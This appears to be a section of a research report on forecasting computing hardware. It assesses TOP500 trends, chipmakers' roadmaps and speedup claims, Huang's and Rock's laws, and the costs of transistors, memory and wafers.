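| Machine | Country | Exaflop/s | Power (MW) | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan | US | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 |
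| Frontier | US | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora | US | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63 |

The top ten did not change between June and November, and only 27 of the 500 machines are new. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) calls that the lowest number of new machines ever recorded "by a wide margin". Efficiency has also nearly stalled, with the best exascale machine only about 20% more efficient than Frontier was four years earlier.

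In 2016 Gara suggested that the industry could reach 100 exaflop/s by 2030, The Next Platform reported. The fastest machine then ran at 93 petaflop/s, so reaching his target would have required speed to double every 1.4 years, about the average pace from 2008 to 2022. At that rate, the fastest machine would now run at about 14 exaflop/s, 6.5 times LineShine's speed. To reach 100 exaflop/s by November 2030, speed would now have to double about every nine months. The power required makes this even less likely. The most efficient machine in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) delivers 73.28 billion FLOP/s per watt, and at that efficiency 100 exaflop/s would take nearly 1,400 MW. Gara's suggestion was closer to a thought experiment than a company plan, but it is almost certain to fail as a forecast.

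Simon (2022) was more cautious in *Scientific Computing Beyond the Exascale Era*. He expected no machine to reach 10 exaflop/s on Linpack before 2030, because machines in the top ten would cost $750 million to $1 billion. He also estimated that they would need around 20 MW, which already looks too low for the very top of the list. His 2030 forecast will fail if the Linpack record rises 4.5-fold within three years. A single large order could do that, and Oak Ridge's next machine, Discovery, is due for delivery in 2028.

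### Zettascale

A zettascale machine would perform 10^21 FLOP/s, a thousand times exascale. Extending the 14-year gap between Roadrunner and Frontier gives 2036. Kogge and Dally reject that date for Linpack. They expect the energy of a 64-bit operation in the arithmetic unit to fall from about 10 picojoules to 2 or 3, and

10^21 operations per second × 2 to 3 × 10^-12 joules = 2,000 to 3,000 MW

for the arithmetic alone, before any data moves. Transistors may keep shrinking, but they see little prospect of packing the wires much closer together, and stacking chips would raise density without saving much energy. They do think a thousandfold gain on particular applications may be possible, through specialised hardware and less precise numbers.

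In October 2025, two Metaculus questions on zettascale had medians of April 2034 and November 2036, with 30 forecasters each. The top Linpack speed would have to double every 11 months to meet the earlier date and every 14 months to meet the later one. The forecasts are far more plausible if speed is measured in shorter number formats.

### AI clusters outside the list

Whether the original extrapolation was correct can depend on the number format. Summit, which arrived in 2018, had 27,648 GPUs, each with a peak of about 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, for a total of about 3.5 exaflop/s. That made it an exascale machine for the arithmetic that neural networks use.

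The gap in speed between number formats has since widened. Lux, which Oak Ridge opened in November 2026, has a 64-bit peak of 0.317 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), but 20 exaflop/s with 8-bit numbers and 40 with 4-bit ones. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that Lux ranks 14th, with a Linpack score of 0.221 exaflop/s. LineShine scores almost ten times as much on Linpack, but only 7.92 exaflop/s on a version of the test that allows shorter formats.

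Many large machines are also missing because entry is voluntary. AI companies have little to gain from entering, since running Linpack interrupts paying work and submitting the result reveals their capacity. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place with Nvidia H100 GPUs, is a rare exception. Chinese national laboratories and the US supercomputing centre in Illinois also don't submit results, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025).

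The largest AI sites are now far bigger than anything on the list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene together have the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s. At about 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s per H100, their combined peak is about 2,100 exaflop/s, so each site is near zettascale if the two are similar in size.

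The TOP500's total performance is also growing much more slowly than AI computing capacity. The combined Linpack speed of the 500 listed machines rose 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, and at that pace it would take eight years to double. Epoch estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 per year. Extrapolating from the TOP500 would therefore greatly underestimate the computing power available for AI. Much of the expansion of AI clusters comes from higher spending, however, so a forecast based on them would overestimate the growth in price-performance.

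## Chipmakers' own roadmaps

AI clusters larger than any on the TOP500 list run mostly on Nvidia chips, so forecasters often take their near-term hardware figures from Nvidia's announcements. Intel and AMD also publish roadmaps. These companies know far more about their unreleased products than outsiders do, but they also want to sell them. Their past forecasts have been much more accurate for some things than for others.

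### Intel's manufacturing processes

In the early 2010s Intel planned a new process every two years, with 14 nm in 2013 and 10 nm in 2015. The 14 nm process arrived about a year late. In July 2015 Intel delayed 10 nm to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 it delayed volume production to 2019. It sold one 10 nm laptop chip in small numbers in 2018, with the built-in graphics switched off, and shipped its first volume product, Ice Lake, in 2019. Intel's original date for 10 nm was four years too early, the date it gave in July 2015 was about two years too early, and the date it gave in April 2018 was correct.

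Intel designed its 10 nm process to fit 2.7 times as many transistors per unit area as the previous one, instead of the usual two times. It planned to do this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, so some layers needed four or more exposures and too many chips came out defective. TSMC's 7 nm process, which had a similar density, reached volume production in 2018. A forecaster who relied on Intel's plan would have been further off than one who relied on the industry as a whole.

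In July 2021 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's new chief executive, announced a plan that the company called "five nodes in four years".

| Process | Date in the 2021 plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | Products in 2021 | Products in November 2021 |
| Intel 4 | Ready in late 2022, products in 2023 | Products in December 2023 |
| Intel 3 | Ready in the second half of 2023 | Products in June 2024 |
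| Intel 20A | 2024 | Dropped in September 2024 |
| Intel 18A | Early 2025 | First products shipped at the end of 2025 |

This went much better than 10 nm, but the slogan made the plan sound more ambitious than it was. Intel 7 was an improved version of the 10 nm process under a new name, and it was nearly finished when Intel announced it. Intel 3 refined Intel 4, and 18A refined 20A. Intel also counted a process as done when it was ready for manufacturing, which can be a year before anyone can buy a chip. By that standard Intel described the plan as essentially complete, but customers could buy chips made on only four of the processes, and the last was most of a year late.

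### Nvidia's release dates

The table lists dates that Nvidia gave for its GPU designs, most of which are for data centres. The last column refers to production shipments because samples and stage demonstrations come much earlier.

| Date of statement | Design | Promised | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Kepler | 2011 | 2012 |
| September 2010 | Maxwell | 2013 | 2014 |
| November 2014 | Volta, for the Summit supercomputer | 2017 | Second half of 2017 |
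| March 2022 | Hopper | July–September 2022 | About October 2022 |
| October 2023 | Blackwell | 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| October 2023 | Blackwell's successor | 2025 | August 2026 |
| June 2024 | Rubin | 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| March 2025 | Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | Not yet due |
| March 2025 | Feynman | 2028 | Not yet due |

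Ampere is missing because Nvidia was already shipping it when the company announced it in May 2020, so there is no forecast to score. Blackwell slipped by a few months after Nvidia had to fix a design flaw. Its successor slipped by about a year, and Nvidia gave the 2025 slot it had reserved for a new design to Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded Blackwell.

Rubin is the clearest success. In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the first samples had shipped and that production shipments would begin in the second half of the year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*). They began in August, when Nvidia also forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for the quarter to 25 October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* called this the fastest ramp in the company's history. Sales that quarter came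 to nearly $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), almost a fifth of the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in Nvidia's own results.

The word "production" in Nvidia's announcements is less reliable than the dates. In January 2026, seven months before the first production shipments, Nvidia described Rubin as in full production. On 31 May, it announced that Rubin was "ramping into full production" (Nvidia, 2026).

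The next step looks less secure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes the March 2026 roadmap, which pairs Rubin Ultra in 2027 with a new rack called Kyber that holds 144 GPUs instead of 72. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because the large circuit board connecting its parts was too hard to manufacture. A fallback design that joined two existing racks had also failed because cloud companies objected to its layout and the work of running it, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged, according to *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese site TechNews. A week later, Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, called the roadmap "intact"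 but did not address the rack, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026).

Both sides could be right, because Rubin Ultra chips could ship in 2027 in an older rack. Customers would then get the chip on time but not the 144-GPU system that Nvidia based its largest performance claims on. Products can also drop out of roadmaps. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a companion chip due at the end of 2026, but it was absent from the roadmap six months later.

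### Intel's promises of 10 to 30 GHz

Intel's clock-speed forecasts were even more optimistic than the industry roadmap's. In December 2000, Intel's researchers said their new transistors would allow 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. In June 2001 they spoke of 20 GHz around 2007, and in 2002 Gelsinger, then Intel's technology chief, said the company was on track for 30 GHz by 2010.

Intel's clock-speed forecasts were too high by a factor of 5 for 2007 and 7.5 for 2010, because heat kept clocks near 4 GHz. The 2001 ITRS table's forecast for 2010 was too high by a factor of only 2.9. Intel had correctly measured how fast a single experimental transistor could switch and based its forecasts on that speed. It cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004.

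Nvidia missed a target in a similar way, but by a smaller margin. Its 2010 roadmap projected that Maxwell would deliver roughly 15 billion 64-bit FLOP/s per watt. The company then left most of the 64-bit circuits out of Maxwell, whose main data-centre card delivered less than 1 billion. Pascal reached the promised level in 2016, three years late.

### Rubin against Blackwell

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported in January 2026 that Nvidia claimed Rubin had five times Blackwell's performance in inference (running a finished model) and 3.5 times its performance in training. To help break down the inference claim, the table lists Nvidia's published specifications for Rubin alongside figures for Blackwell from Nvidia's GB200 page and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*. Speeds are peak petaflop/s per GPU.

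| | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit, dense | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 8-bit, dense | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| 16-bit, dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 32-bit, standard units | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 64-bit | 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.8 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4 |
| Transistors (billions) | 208 | 336 | 1.6 |
| Dies | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Sparsity is a way to skip multiplications by zero. In its usual form on Nvidia chips, at least two of every four neighbouring numbers must be zero, and the rated speed then doubles. Many models don't meet that condition without extra work, so the dense figure, which assumes no skipping, is the safer one to compare. Nvidia's fivefold claim divides Rubin's sparse speed by Blackwell's dense speed, 50 by 10. It breaks down as

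5 = 1.43 (sparse against dense) × 2.19 (extra 4-bit hardware) × 1.6 (gain at 16 bits) × 1 (dies)

The second factor comes from the speed of 4-bit operations relative to 16-bit ones, which is 4 times on Blackwell and 8.75 times on Rubin. The third matches the growth in transistor count; Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the figure for Rubin. Rubin therefore gets about as much 16-bit performance from each transistor as Blackwell does.

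The choice of factor greatly affects a forecast. The first production shipments of the two designs were about 1.75 years apart. Over that period, a fivefold gain equals a doubling every nine months, while a 1.6-fold gain equals a doubling every 2.6 years.

A developer who already trains with 8-bit numbers gets a like-for-like gain of 3.5 times, at least on paper. But that gain came partly from giving the short formats a larger share of the chip, and memory bandwidth rose by a factor of only 2.4, which limits the speedup for any program that spends its time waiting for data. In January, before anyone could test the product, *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) estimated that a Rubin rack would run most unmodified programs 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack.

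The choice of baseline can also change the multiple. In March 2025 Nvidia claimed that a Rubin rack would be 3.3 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack, and ten months later it claimed a factor of 5 over the original Blackwell. It rated Rubin at 3,600 petaflop/s per rack both times. The lower multiple is 3,600 divided by the 1,080 dense petaflop/s that Nvidia lists for Blackwell Ultra. Comparing product pages can also understate the improvement. Nvidia lists 16-bit speed as 360 petaflop/s for a Blackwell rack and 288 for a Rubin rack, but only the Blackwell figure assumes sparsity.

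Extra dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside one package, account for part of the gain in the previous comparison but none in this one. Nvidia rated Blackwell at 20 petaflop/s and Hopper at 4, also a factor of 5. Halving the bits per number gave a factor of 2 and using two dies instead of one gave another 2, leaving a factor of 1.25. Nvidia has also changed what it calls a GPU. In March 2025 it counted dies and called the Rubin rack NVL144. In January 2026 it went back to counting packages and renamed the same rack NVL72, which doubled the speed "per GPU" without changing the hardware.

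The specifications have been much more accurate than the multiples. Nvidia still lists the 4-bit speed it announced for the Rubin rack in March 2025, and the 8-bit speed it lists is 5% higher than announced. The memory bandwidth figure changed more, from 13 TB/s per GPU in March 2025 to 22 TB/s in January 2026 and 19.2 TB/s now.

Claims about cost are the hardest to check. In January Nvidia said that Rubin would cut the cost of producing a token (a word or piece of a word) by "up to 10x", according to IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026). On its product page, Nvidia specifies one model, inputs of about 32,000 tokens, outputs of about 8,000 and a highly interactive service, and warns that the performance is subject to change. These conditions do not include the price of either rack. Nvidia's claim that Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs is a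 projection for training a 10-trillion-parameter model within a month.

### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's co-founder, is the claim that the speed of AI chips grows much faster than Moore's law would allow. Its best-known version, from 2024, is a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s on Pascal in 2016 to 20,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP/s with sparsity on Blackwell in 2024. That is a doubling every 0.8 years.

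Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4, sparsity for 2 and the second die for 2. Most of the remaining factor of 66 comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, and from better manufacturing. In 2023 William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a similar account of an earlier thousandfold gain, over the ten years to 2022. He credited shorter number formats with a factor of 16, more complex instructions with 12.5, manufacturing with 2.5 and sparsity with 2. Only sparsity contributed less than manufacturing, the part closest to Moore's law. Nvidia has been open about these sources, but a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that they will all continue. Number formats that are already down to 4 bits can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

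In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT collected the peak speeds of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released up to 2025 and fitted a separate exponential curve to each number format.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's law, mixed formats | 138% | 0.8 years |
| 16-bit, dense | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit, dense | 51% | 1.67 years |
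| 64-bit | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |

The team concludes that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. The difference is far larger over ten years, when growth of 138% a year compounds to a factor of about 5,800 and growth of 62% to a factor of about 130.

Even these slower rates include some one-time gains. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. The 32-bit series counts TF32, a format that tensor cores use in place of true 32-bit numbers, with only about as many digits as a 16-bit number. A simple check is to start with Volta, the first design with tensor cores. Its 16-bit speed was 125 trillion FLOP/s in 2017 and Rubin's is 4,000 trillion, which is five doublings in nine years, or one every 1.8 years. Speed per die doubled every 2.25 years.

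The choice of chips also affects the result. Epoch AI, which pooled about 170 devices from several makers and treated tensor cores separately, found growth of 36% a year at 16 bits, or a doubling about every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to chips that few people use for AI. That is a good reason to prefer their figure for the speed of the chips AI companies buy, but the early jump to tensor cores is still not repeatable.

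### AMD's efficiency goals

In June 2014 AMD set a goal of making its laptop processors 25 times as energy-efficient by 2020. It defined efficiency as the average score on a processor benchmark and a graphics benchmark, divided by the energy a laptop uses in a typical pattern of work, idling and sleep. In 2020 AMD announced a 31.7-fold gain. Its 2020 chip was about five times as fast as the 2014 baseline and used about a sixth of the energy.

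AMD met the target as it had defined it, but much of the gain came from lower power use when the laptop was mostly idle. The two chips were rated at 35 W and 45 W, so performance per watt at full load rose only about fourfold. The fourfold figure is the relevant one for a data-centre chip that runs at full load day and night.

AMD's second goal, set in September 2021, was a 30-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2020 and 2025 for servers used in AI training and scientific computing. The baseline was a server with four of its MI50 accelerators. AMD weighted the two uses by their expected share of energy consumption. In June 2025 it announced a 38-fold gain.

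Part of the 38-fold gain again came from how AMD defined the goal. The MI50 dated from 2018 and had no equivalent of tensor cores. From that chip to the MI355X of 2025, rated 16-bit speed per watt rose about 20-fold and rated 64-bit speed per watt about 2.5-fold. A weighted average of those two numbers can't reach 38, so the rest must come from other parts of the calculation, such as measured instead of rated speeds or shorter number formats. AMD had named 16-bit arithmetic only as an example of the formats that would count. Its current goal is a 20-fold gain in whole-rack efficiency between 2024 and 2030.

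### Which announcements to rely on

Roadmap dates less than a year ahead are the most reliable. By then the company has working samples, and its customers are preparing buildings and power supplies for the product. A missed date soon becomes obvious and can lead investors to sue. Since 2022, Nvidia has met such dates to within about three months, and specifications published at the same stage can be trusted about as much.

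For dates two or more years ahead, a delay of about a year is a reasonable default, with some chance of cancellation or a much longer delay if the plan depends on an unproven manufacturing step. Chipmakers have an incentive to announce ambitious dates, which persuade customers to wait instead of buying from a rival and get suppliers to invest in time. Such dates could also lead customers to stop buying the current product, but that risk is smaller while demand exceeds supply, as it has for Nvidia.

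The speedup multiples that chipmakers advertise are accurate in a narrow sense but nearly useless for measuring a trend. The company chooses the baseline, number format and workload after it knows the results, so it can usually report a large multiple without publishing a false number. A better measure is to divide one chip's dense speed by another's in the same format.

Targets with a published definition are better evidence because outsiders can check them, and AMD met both of its targets. But a company announces a goal when its engineers already have a good idea of how to reach it, so two successes don't show that the average efficiency forecast is cautious. They are also weak evidence about any measure other than the one in the definition.

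### Performance without prices

None of these roadmaps contains a price. Nvidia typically doesn't publish official prices for its top data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their chips out of the price analysis for lack of data. For the rest, launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance.

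Manufacturing cost is also currently a poor guide to price. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Shilov, so its prices averaged about four times its direct costs. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, prices would halve and price-performance would double without any improvement in the chips. Strong demand could instead push prices up, and a 60% rise in price per GPU would cancel Rubin's gain over Blackwell at 16 bits. Shilov also reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its next fiscal year.

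## Factory costs and the price of a transistor

Nvidia's margin can change GPU prices a lot, but hardware can keep getting cheaper for decades only if the cost of making each transistor keeps falling. That cost has fallen since the 1960s, mainly because manufacturers fitted more transistors onto each wafer. Over the same period, chip factories, or fabs, became far more expensive, and since the 1990s people in the industry have worried that rising fab costs would stop transistors from getting cheaper.

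### Rock's law

Rock's law is the rule that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. According to Conversable Economist (2025), Gordon Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an investor on Intel's board. *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) applies the same rate to the cost of chipmaking tools.

A leading factory now costs about $25 billion. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned US investment, enough for an estimated four more fabs, according to TechNews' *台積電加碼美國投資 1,000 億美元！估有望再增建 4 座晶圓廠* (2026). The industry site Abachy gives a range of $20–30 billion. The table extends Rock's law to 2026 from three earlier costs, the first two from an unsigned website, *The Fab visualizations*, and the third from EPFL.

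| Starting year | Cost then | Rock's law for 2026 | Forecast ÷ outcome | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $0.2 billion | $580 billion | 23 | 6.6 years |
| About 1992 | $1 billion | $360 billion | 14 | 7.3 years |
| 2015 | $14 billion | $94 billion | 4 | 13 years |

The last row probably understates the growth, because the 2015 figure matches an unusually large Samsung plant. Even so, Rock's law was far too pessimistic. US consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so the inflation-adjusted cost of a factory has doubled only about every nine years.

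Forecasts that started from recent costs and covered shorter periods were more accurate. In 2012 the research firm Gartner expected a leading fab to cost $15–20 billion by 2020, and TSMC's 5 nm plant in Tainan, which began volume production that year, cost about $17 billion. *Semiconductor fab capital-cost escalation*, a set of notes from a 2013 lecture, gives a reasonable estimate of $10–20 billion. The notes also say that Intel had "probably built the last one" because companies would now need partners, but TSMC has since built several, mostly with its own money.

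### From the factory to the transistor

An expensive factory does not necessarily make expensive transistors.

cost per transistor = wafer cost / working transistors per wafer

Factory costs affect the price of a transistor only through the cost per wafer. TSMC's original 2020 plan for Arizona was to spend $12 billion on a plant that would process 20,000 wafers a month. Spread over five years at full output, that comes to $10,000 per wafer. At half output, it would be $20,000.

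For decades, the number of transistors produced grew faster than the cost of producing them, consistent with the roadmaps' assumption that cost per function would fall 25% a year. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argued that the cost per transistor was still falling even though factories were becoming more expensive. If density doubles and a wafer costs 40% more, the cost of each transistor falls to 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 times its previous level, and two such generations roughly halve it.

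Suppose instead that density rises 1.6 times and the wafer price 1.5 times. Then

1.5 / 1.6 ≈ 0.94

so the cost per transistor falls by only about 6%, and halving it takes 11 generations. A small change in yield, the share of chips that work, can cancel even that. If the old process yielded 80% and the new one yields 70%, the cost per transistor rises by 7%.

The identity leaves out the costs of design and lithography masks. A company pays these once per product, so they matter most for chips that sell in small numbers. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports a prediction that low-volume chips made on the newest process would eventually cost more than their predecessors. Nvidia sells its main AI chips by the million, so its design and mask costs per chip are small.

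### The dispute over 28 nm

TSMC began mass production at 28 nm around 2011. Three years later Handel Jones, who heads the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), estimated that a logic gate would cost more at 20 nm and at 16 or 14 nm than at 28 nm. He was then arguing for a rival type of transistor. Or-Bach made the same claim about the cost of a transistor that year. His company develops 3D chips, so he also had an interest in the conclusion.

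In December 2023, Milind Shah of Google said in a course at IEDM, the main conference on transistor technology, that the usual 0.7-fold reduction in cost had "stalled at 28 nm" and that cost had been flat since. His chart showed the cost of 100 million gates relative to 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, however, reports that this cost had risen since 2012.

Intel had disputed the claim from the start. In presentations to investors between 2014 and 2017, it multiplied the area per transistor by the cost per unit area and showed that the cost per transistor was still falling on trend. It argued that wafer costs were rising faster than before, but that it was offsetting this by shrinking its transistors more than usual. The charts were in relative units, so outsiders could not check the costs. They also assumed good yields, which Intel then failed to get at 10 nm.

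Economists have approached the question through prices. Kenneth Flamm, in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), found that the cost of making a transistor had fallen by 20–30% a year while the old pattern lasted, and that price declines for Intel's processors later slowed sharply. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel disagreed about the prices, arguing that the standard indexes understated the decline because Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips. They estimated that performance-adjusted processor prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013. Neither result settles the dispute about transistor costs, because a price index also reflects changes in chip design and in Intel's margin.

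Jones's own later figures don't clearly support a halt. An IBS table for phone processors, in which the 3 nm column was a forecast, gives every term in the identity:

| Process | Wafer price | Working chips per wafer | Transistors per chip (billions) | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | $5,912 | 360 | 3.3 | $4.98 |
| 10 nm | $8,389 | 512 | 4.3 | $3.81 |
| 7 nm | $9,965 | 546 | 6.9 | $2.65 |
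| 5 nm | $12,500 | 530 | 10.5 | $2.25 |
| 3 nm | $15,500 | 509 | 14.1 | $2.16 |

In these figures, the cost keeps falling after 16 nm, but the last step lowers it by only 4%. The magazine Asterisk also reports IBS data and gives the same $2.16 at 3 nm, but it shows the cost rising from 28 nm to that point. The two accounts can't both be right if they use the same unit, but Asterisk doesn't state its unit.

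The result depends heavily on the wafer price. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer on TSMC's 4NP process, part of the 5 nm family, costs $17,000. Using that price instead of $12,500 raises the 5 nm cost to $3.06, which is 15% more than at 7 nm rather than 15% less.

Nvidia's GPUs allow a rough check over a longer period. Its largest 28 nm chip of 2012 had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, and Blackwell, from 2024, has about 130 million. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that a 28 nm wafer sold for about $2,900 in 2020, so Blackwell's wafer is 5.9 times as expensive and holds ten times as many transistors. If yields are similar, the cost per transistor fell by about 40% in 12 years, or 4 to 5% a year. The fall would be larger if measured against the price of a 28 nm wafer when the process was new.

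Transistors have therefore probably kept getting cheaper since 28 nm, but at a small fraction of the old rate. For a forecast of price-performance, whether transistor prices now fall by 0% or 5% a year matters much less than the drop from 25%. Most of the recent gains in FLOP/s per dollar must have come from getting more FLOP/s out of each transistor.

### What an AI accelerator costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of a Blackwell GPU. The B200 combines two large logic dies with 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. The last column assumes a price of $35,000, the middle of the reported range.

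| Part | Cost | Share of sale price |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 8% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 3% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 3% |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $28,600 | 82% |

Epoch AI built these figures from analysts' estimates and company accounts, and some are very uncertain. The loss from failed packages, for example, could be from $420 to $1,700. The margin also has to cover research and software, and Nvidia probably earns less on the complete servers that most customers buy. SemiAnalysis estimated a gross margin of over 85% for the H100.

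Higher wafer prices explain very little of what Nvidia charges for a GPU. The logic dies cost about $1,140 per GPU, including those lost in packaging. If TSMC raised its wafer price by 10%, the GPU would cost $114 more to make, or 0.3% of Nvidia's price. If Nvidia raised its price enough to keep the same percentage margin, the increase would still be under 2%. Wafer prices would have to quadruple to raise the GPU's price by 10% through cost alone.

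Memory accounts for more of an AI chip's component cost than logic does, and its share is growing. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) covers the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Memory rose from 52% of these chips' component cost in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13–14%. The four companies' annual spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion to $32 billion.

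### Memory and wafer prices in 2026

DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, then became much more expensive. Its contract price rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast of another 10–15% rise in the fourth, which would make DRAM nearly three times as expensive as in the first quarter. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) puts the DRAM industry's third-quarter revenue at $192.6 billion, about four times TSMC's.

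The market researcher TrendForce expects the HBM4 memory used in Nvidia's Rubin to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24–44 per gigabyte, compared with about $15 in Epoch AI's estimate for the B200. Rubin carries 288 GB, so its memory alone would cost $6,900 to $12,700, more than everything in a B200 costs. If the B200's 192 GB were priced at the HBM4 rate, the chip would cost $2,200 to $7,000 more to make, an increase equal to 6–20% of its selling price.

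Shortages can also change the product. IT之家 relays a report that Nvidia is considering 8 layers of memory per stack instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra. The same supply of memory chips would then be enough for 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory, a loss that peak FLOP/s per dollar does not measure.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by half. This looks too extreme, because the companies would then spend 9% less on everything else, including processors and buildings, in the middle of an expansion.

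Wafer prices have moved much less. In July, TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) reported that TSMC would charge up to 10% more from 2027 because of the cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories. In September, NOWnews' *iPhone明年恐又漲？* (2026) put the increase at 3–6%, and in November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had been notified of larger increases. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported that TSMC was also considering a 20% rise for packaging. TSMC has confirmed none of this. A 10% rise for wafers and a 20% rise for packaging would add about $330 to a B200, or 1% of its price.

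### Capital cost and AI demand

Pessimists argue that factories will become so expensive that nobody can justify building the next one. TSMC's accounts so far support the counterargument that AI companies now pay enough for chips to cover the cost. TSMC typically invests 30–50% of its revenue in factories and equipment, according to Conversable Economist. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports capital spending of $13.84 billion on revenue of $46.72 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or 30%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports a full-year budget of $60–64 billion. To reach it, TSMC would have to spend 36–45% of its expected revenue in the fourth quarter. Record spending is therefore still within the company's usual range, and its gross margin was 66.4%.

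Chipmakers cannot quickly remove every limit on production by spending more. Tom's Hardware reports that some equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six months before, and that TSMC has stopped bargaining for discounts on it. Epoch AI finds that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. In a later analysis, it expects advanced wafers to become a tighter limit as Rubin moves to 3 nm.

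AI demand funds more factories but does not necessarily make each transistor cheaper. SemiAnalysis describes a record boom in which improvements in chip cost "have slowed to a crawl". Capital costs are therefore unlikely to stop new process generations while demand lasts, but plentiful capital is weak evidence that price-performance will improve at its old rate again.

A fall in AI spending could raise or lower chip prices. Underused factories would raise the cost per wafer and make the next generation harder to finance. But the existing factories would already be paid for, so chipmakers might cut prices to keep them busy, and Nvidia's margin could shrink too. Price-performance could then improve sharply for a year or two while investment in later improvements largely stopped, and a forecaster who extrapolated from those years would be far too optimistic.

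## Statistical tests of forecasting rules: production volume against time

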